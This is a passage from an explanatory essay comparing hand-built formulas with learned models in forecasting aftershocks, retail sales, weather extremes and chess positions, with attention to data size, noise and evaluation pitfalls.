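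p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)))

This model had an AUC of 0.86. After an earthquake with one metre of slip, it gives a cell 10 km away a score of 0.71 and a cell 100 km away a score of 0.19. It predicts that aftershocks mostly happen near the rupture, and over a wider area after a bigger slip.

These scores can't be used as probabilities. Both the regression and the network learned from a sample with equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, although aftershocks are rare in real maps. Only 5.4% of the test cells with a score above 0.5 contained an aftershock. AUC doesn't measure this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

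The network looked impressive mainly because the formula it beat was a poor one. Several of the same researchers had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 in 2017 with simple measures of stress. Six of the network's 12 inputs added no information, because they were the other six stress values with a minus sign. The maps had many cells, but the test covered only 57 large earthquakes. Cells around the same earthquake are not independent because they share its rupture, just as all the plays in a football game share one result.

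Mignan notes in *Forecasting aftershocks* that Brendan Meade, the senior author of the original study, published a reply. But the equal AUCs on the same test earthquakes are hard to explain away.

Seismologists have a much stronger formula for forecasting when and where earthquakes will follow one another. It is called ETAS, for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, and the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced it in 1988. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) uses ETAS as its regional baseline, in which the expected rate of earthquakes at a given place and time is

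μ + Σ k(M) · g(time since) · f(distance)

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. Each one raises the rate by an amount k that grows with its magnitude M, and this effect fades with time and distance. People based this form on regularities observed over decades, and an algorithm fits the constants for each region. ETAS is therefore closer to the Poisson model of soccer goals than to plain Elo.

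Stockman and Lawson (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, compared ETAS with five neural models that learn the shape of these effects from data, and none did better than ETAS. An earlier benchmark was unreliable because it contained leakage and left out the region's largest earthquake sequence, even though rare, large events matter most in this field. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) describes newer comparisons with the same general result and argues for building the known laws of seismology into the networks.

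Some evidence suggests that neural models have an advantage on messier data. *Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence with a Neural Point Process* (2023) found that a neural model and the ETAS formula forecast about equally well when the data contained only earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. Adding smaller earthquakes from a more detailed catalogue made ETAS's forecasts worse, while the neural model's got neither worse nor better. Catalogues miss many small earthquakes, especially just after a large one, and ETAS treats the gaps as real quiet periods.

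### Sales and other business series

A common formula for forecasting sales, exponential smoothing, works much like Elo. After each period, it moves the forecast by a fixed share of the error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual sales − old forecast)

If α is 0.2, the last forecast was 100 and actual sales were 110, the next forecast is 102. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. Spyros Makridakis has run public contests, the M competitions, to test whether other methods forecast better.

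The fourth, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series from business, finance, demography and other fields. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), six of the 49 competitors used only machine learning, and all six did worse than an average of three simple statistical methods. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' own account, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of other methods.

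A hybrid by Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won. It gave each series its own exponential smoothing constants and used neural networks, trained on many series at once, to forecast what the smoothing left over. The runners-up used gradient-boosted trees to set the weights for combining several standard methods on each series. Both entries applied hand-made formulas to individual series and trained the learned part on thousands of series.

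Many of the yearly series in M4 contained only a few dozen numbers, so a separate network for each would have had very little to learn from. The hourly series had at least 700 observations each. On these, *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) found that simple machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones and came close to the contest's winner. Pure machine learning therefore failed in M4 partly because many of the individual series were too short.

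The next contest, M5, ended in 2020 with the opposite result. Entrants forecast daily sales for about 30,000 product-store combinations across ten Walmart stores. Gradient-boosted trees trained across many of these series won, with an error about 22% lower than the best exponential-smoothing benchmark's.

The main change was in the data. M4's series had little in common, and entrants knew almost nothing about them except past values. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) describes the new series as grouped and correlated, with many days without sales. They also shared a calendar and came with data on prices and special events. A model could learn from thousands of products how a price cut or a holiday affects sales and apply this to a product with a short history, which exponential smoothing can't do when applied to each series separately.

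Even so, the 30,000 series were not independent. The data covered a little over five years, so the sales histories of all the products included the same five Christmases. If one of them was unusual, it was unusual for all the products in a store. Over nine in ten of the roughly 5,500 teams also did worse than the best smoothing benchmark, so most entrants gained nothing from more flexible methods.

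Pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, extend this sharing from one retailer's series to huge collections of unrelated series. They forecast a new series without further fitting, as TabPFN does with a new table. On several public benchmarks, the best of them had by 2025 matched or beaten methods fitted to each series. That is a large change from M4, but some of the test series may have been in the training data, just as old matches may have been in the training data of language models.

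### Weather

A physics-based weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to move it forward in small time steps. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on how past states developed. Its training data comes mainly from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model.

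The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both physics-based and learned models. It put its first learned model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, which produces many possible forecasts, that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned models beat the physics-based ones on most measures, typically reducing errors several days ahead by 5% to 15%. For rain the reduction was about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. The learned models also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimated their strength.

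The learned ensemble also typically makes 10% to 20% fewer large errors in five-day forecasts of winter temperature outside the tropics, according to Haiden (2026). In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the two systems together, and its learned model now forecasts waves and snow cover as well. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the learned model's wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of the new physics-based version.

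The training data is very large by the standards of sport. ECMWF trained the ensemble version on reanalysis for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on more recent analyses. Each global map covers many distant regions with different weather but the same physical laws, so a network can learn how a storm develops from storms in every ocean. This gives it many more examples than the number of dates suggests, since the 44 years contain only about 2,300 weeks and one day's weather is very similar to the next day's.

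The learned model still depends on physics. The reanalysis relies on a physics-based model, and AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere made by ECMWF's physics-based system. The network has replaced only the step that predicts the future atmosphere from that estimate.

#### Record-breaking weather

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned models fail on weather outside their experience. They identified every place and month in which the weather broke the record for 1979 to 2017. The journal version, published in April 2026, counts 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places. Most of the learned models beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, on average weather. But HRES was better on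 records at almost every forecast range, and the learned models fell further short the more the weather exceeded the record.

Part of this result comes from scoring only the days that broke a record. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37 or 41. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 39, which is two degrees too low whenever the record is broken. A forecaster who always predicts 41 will be exactly right on those days. Over all days, though, the average squared error is 4 for the first forecast and 8 for the second.

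Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and also compared the models on days when the forecast itself exceeded the record, where HRES still came out ahead. But Zhang later worked on a study that weakened the original conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three learned models in 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the models forecast the following numbers:

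| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES catches the most records, but two in three of its warnings are false alarms. Aurora misses almost three-quarters of the records, but most of those it forecasts do occur. HRES does better on a score that counts only missed records, while the learned models do better on one that heavily penalises false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast an extreme.

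Probability forecasts avoid much of this difficulty, because a model can give a record a 30% chance instead of having to choose whether to predict one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022 (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, 2026). They also tested a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble. For each place, a regression with six constants, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, adjusted the ensemble's average and spread. The table gives the improvements over the uncorrected ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The first column of scores uses the continuous version of the RPS, and the second uses the Brier score for whether a heat record would be broken.

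| Forecast | All temperatures | Heat records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, corrected by regression | 14% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 17% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 25% | 24% |

The learned ensembles did best on records as well as on ordinary days. The regression achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement with six constants per place. Two years of daily forecasts gave it about 120 cases per constant, well above Dawes's rule of thumb. As with FIFA's ratings, fitting only the last step of an expert-built system improved its predictions a lot.

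The size of the advantage on records depends on which data set we treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 heat records and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Judged against the first, the physics-based ensemble beat the two learned ones on records at some hours of the day. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better check. Against those, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% to 19%.

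Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that four learned ensembles kept their advantage over the physics-based ensemble even for heat far beyond the old record. In forecasts two days ahead, much of that advantage came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The most extreme category also contained only 28 events, some of them probably from the same heatwave. For wind the results were mixed, and one of the four learned models did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

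So learned models may still be able to forecast unprecedented weather, despite the 2025 finding. A record for one town may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so a global model's training data may include something similar. Learned ensembles now seem to forecast heat better than physics-based ones. There is less reason to trust them on extreme wind, and ECMWF's learned models still underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones.

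### Chess positions

A chess program looks many moves ahead and judges the positions it reaches. For years Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, judged them with a formula. Experts wrote terms for concepts such as king safety, and the developers tuned the constants by having versions of the program play each other. In a sense, this tuning already fitted the constants to results, so the remaining question was whether a network could learn a better form than the one the experts wrote.

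In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, NNUE, that judges a position from basic inputs such as where the pieces stand. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained it on millions of positions, each labelled with the program's own evaluation after a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate the result of that search without searching, so it could become better than the hand-made formula that had helped to produce its training data.

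The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the network made the program at least 80 Elo points stronger in tests, even though it roughly halved the number of positions the program could search per second. An 80-point lead means an expected score of 61% against the old version. For a while the developers kept both methods. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, describes a version from the same month that gained about another 20 points by using the network when the two sides had similar material and the faster formula otherwise.

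As the networks improved, the formula stopped being useful. The developers deleted it in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the networks, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. With that gap, the formula would score about 19% against the networks. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula.

People still design much of the program, including the hand-written search that looks ahead and the network's inputs. For version 18, the developers gave the network new inputs that describe threats between pieces, and they report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. They report a further gain of up to 44 points for version 19, which has a new network design. Both figures are for whole releases, so they also include other improvements.

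Chess programs can generate more training data than any sport can. A computer that evaluated 1,000 positions a second would produce 86 million labelled examples in a day, about 400 times the number of matches in the 2017 soccer contest. Luck also has little effect on the labels, because a search of the same position to the same depth gives much the same answer every time, whereas a soccer team can play well and lose.

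Testing is just as easy. After 40,000 games between two versions, the standard error of the difference in strength is under two Elo points, so developers can keep small improvements and reject changes that only looked good by chance. The Premier League plays 380 matches a season and would need more than a century to play 40,000.

### Data, luck and change

Fitting weights adds an error of about pσ²/n, which helps explain why these fields had such different results. The formula is exact only for simple regressions, but the same quantities matter for larger models. Suppose we want to fit 100 weights and keep the added error to 0.01. We need 9,000 independent cases if luck and unknown facts account for 90% of the variation in the outcome, and 1,000 if they account for 10%.

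Dawes had data on only a few students, and their grades were hard to predict, so equal weights were good enough. The aftershock network had data on many cells but few large earthquakes, and a simple effect of distance explained most of what anyone could predict. Chess programs have almost unlimited positions with precise labels, so there is little reason to keep an expert's approximation. Weather forecasting is closer to chess, because the same physics produces new examples all over the world every day.

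The formula assumes that the best weights stay the same. In chess they largely do, because the rules are fixed. In weather forecasting, a change in how the input data are produced can make a model less accurate. When ECMWF was preparing its May 2026 upgrade, the new physics-based system estimated the starting state of the atmosphere slightly differently. With these new inputs, the first version of AIFS made errors in temperature near the ground that were up to 20% larger, according to Clare and colleagues, although the weather itself was the same.

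ECMWF ran the new system on dates in 2024 and fine-tuned the model on about six months of the resulting data, which solved most of the problem. A small loss remained in the Arctic, probably because those months included little winter sea ice. Sports forecasters can't create new data this way, so if a soccer league changes its rules, they have to wait for teams to play under the new ones.
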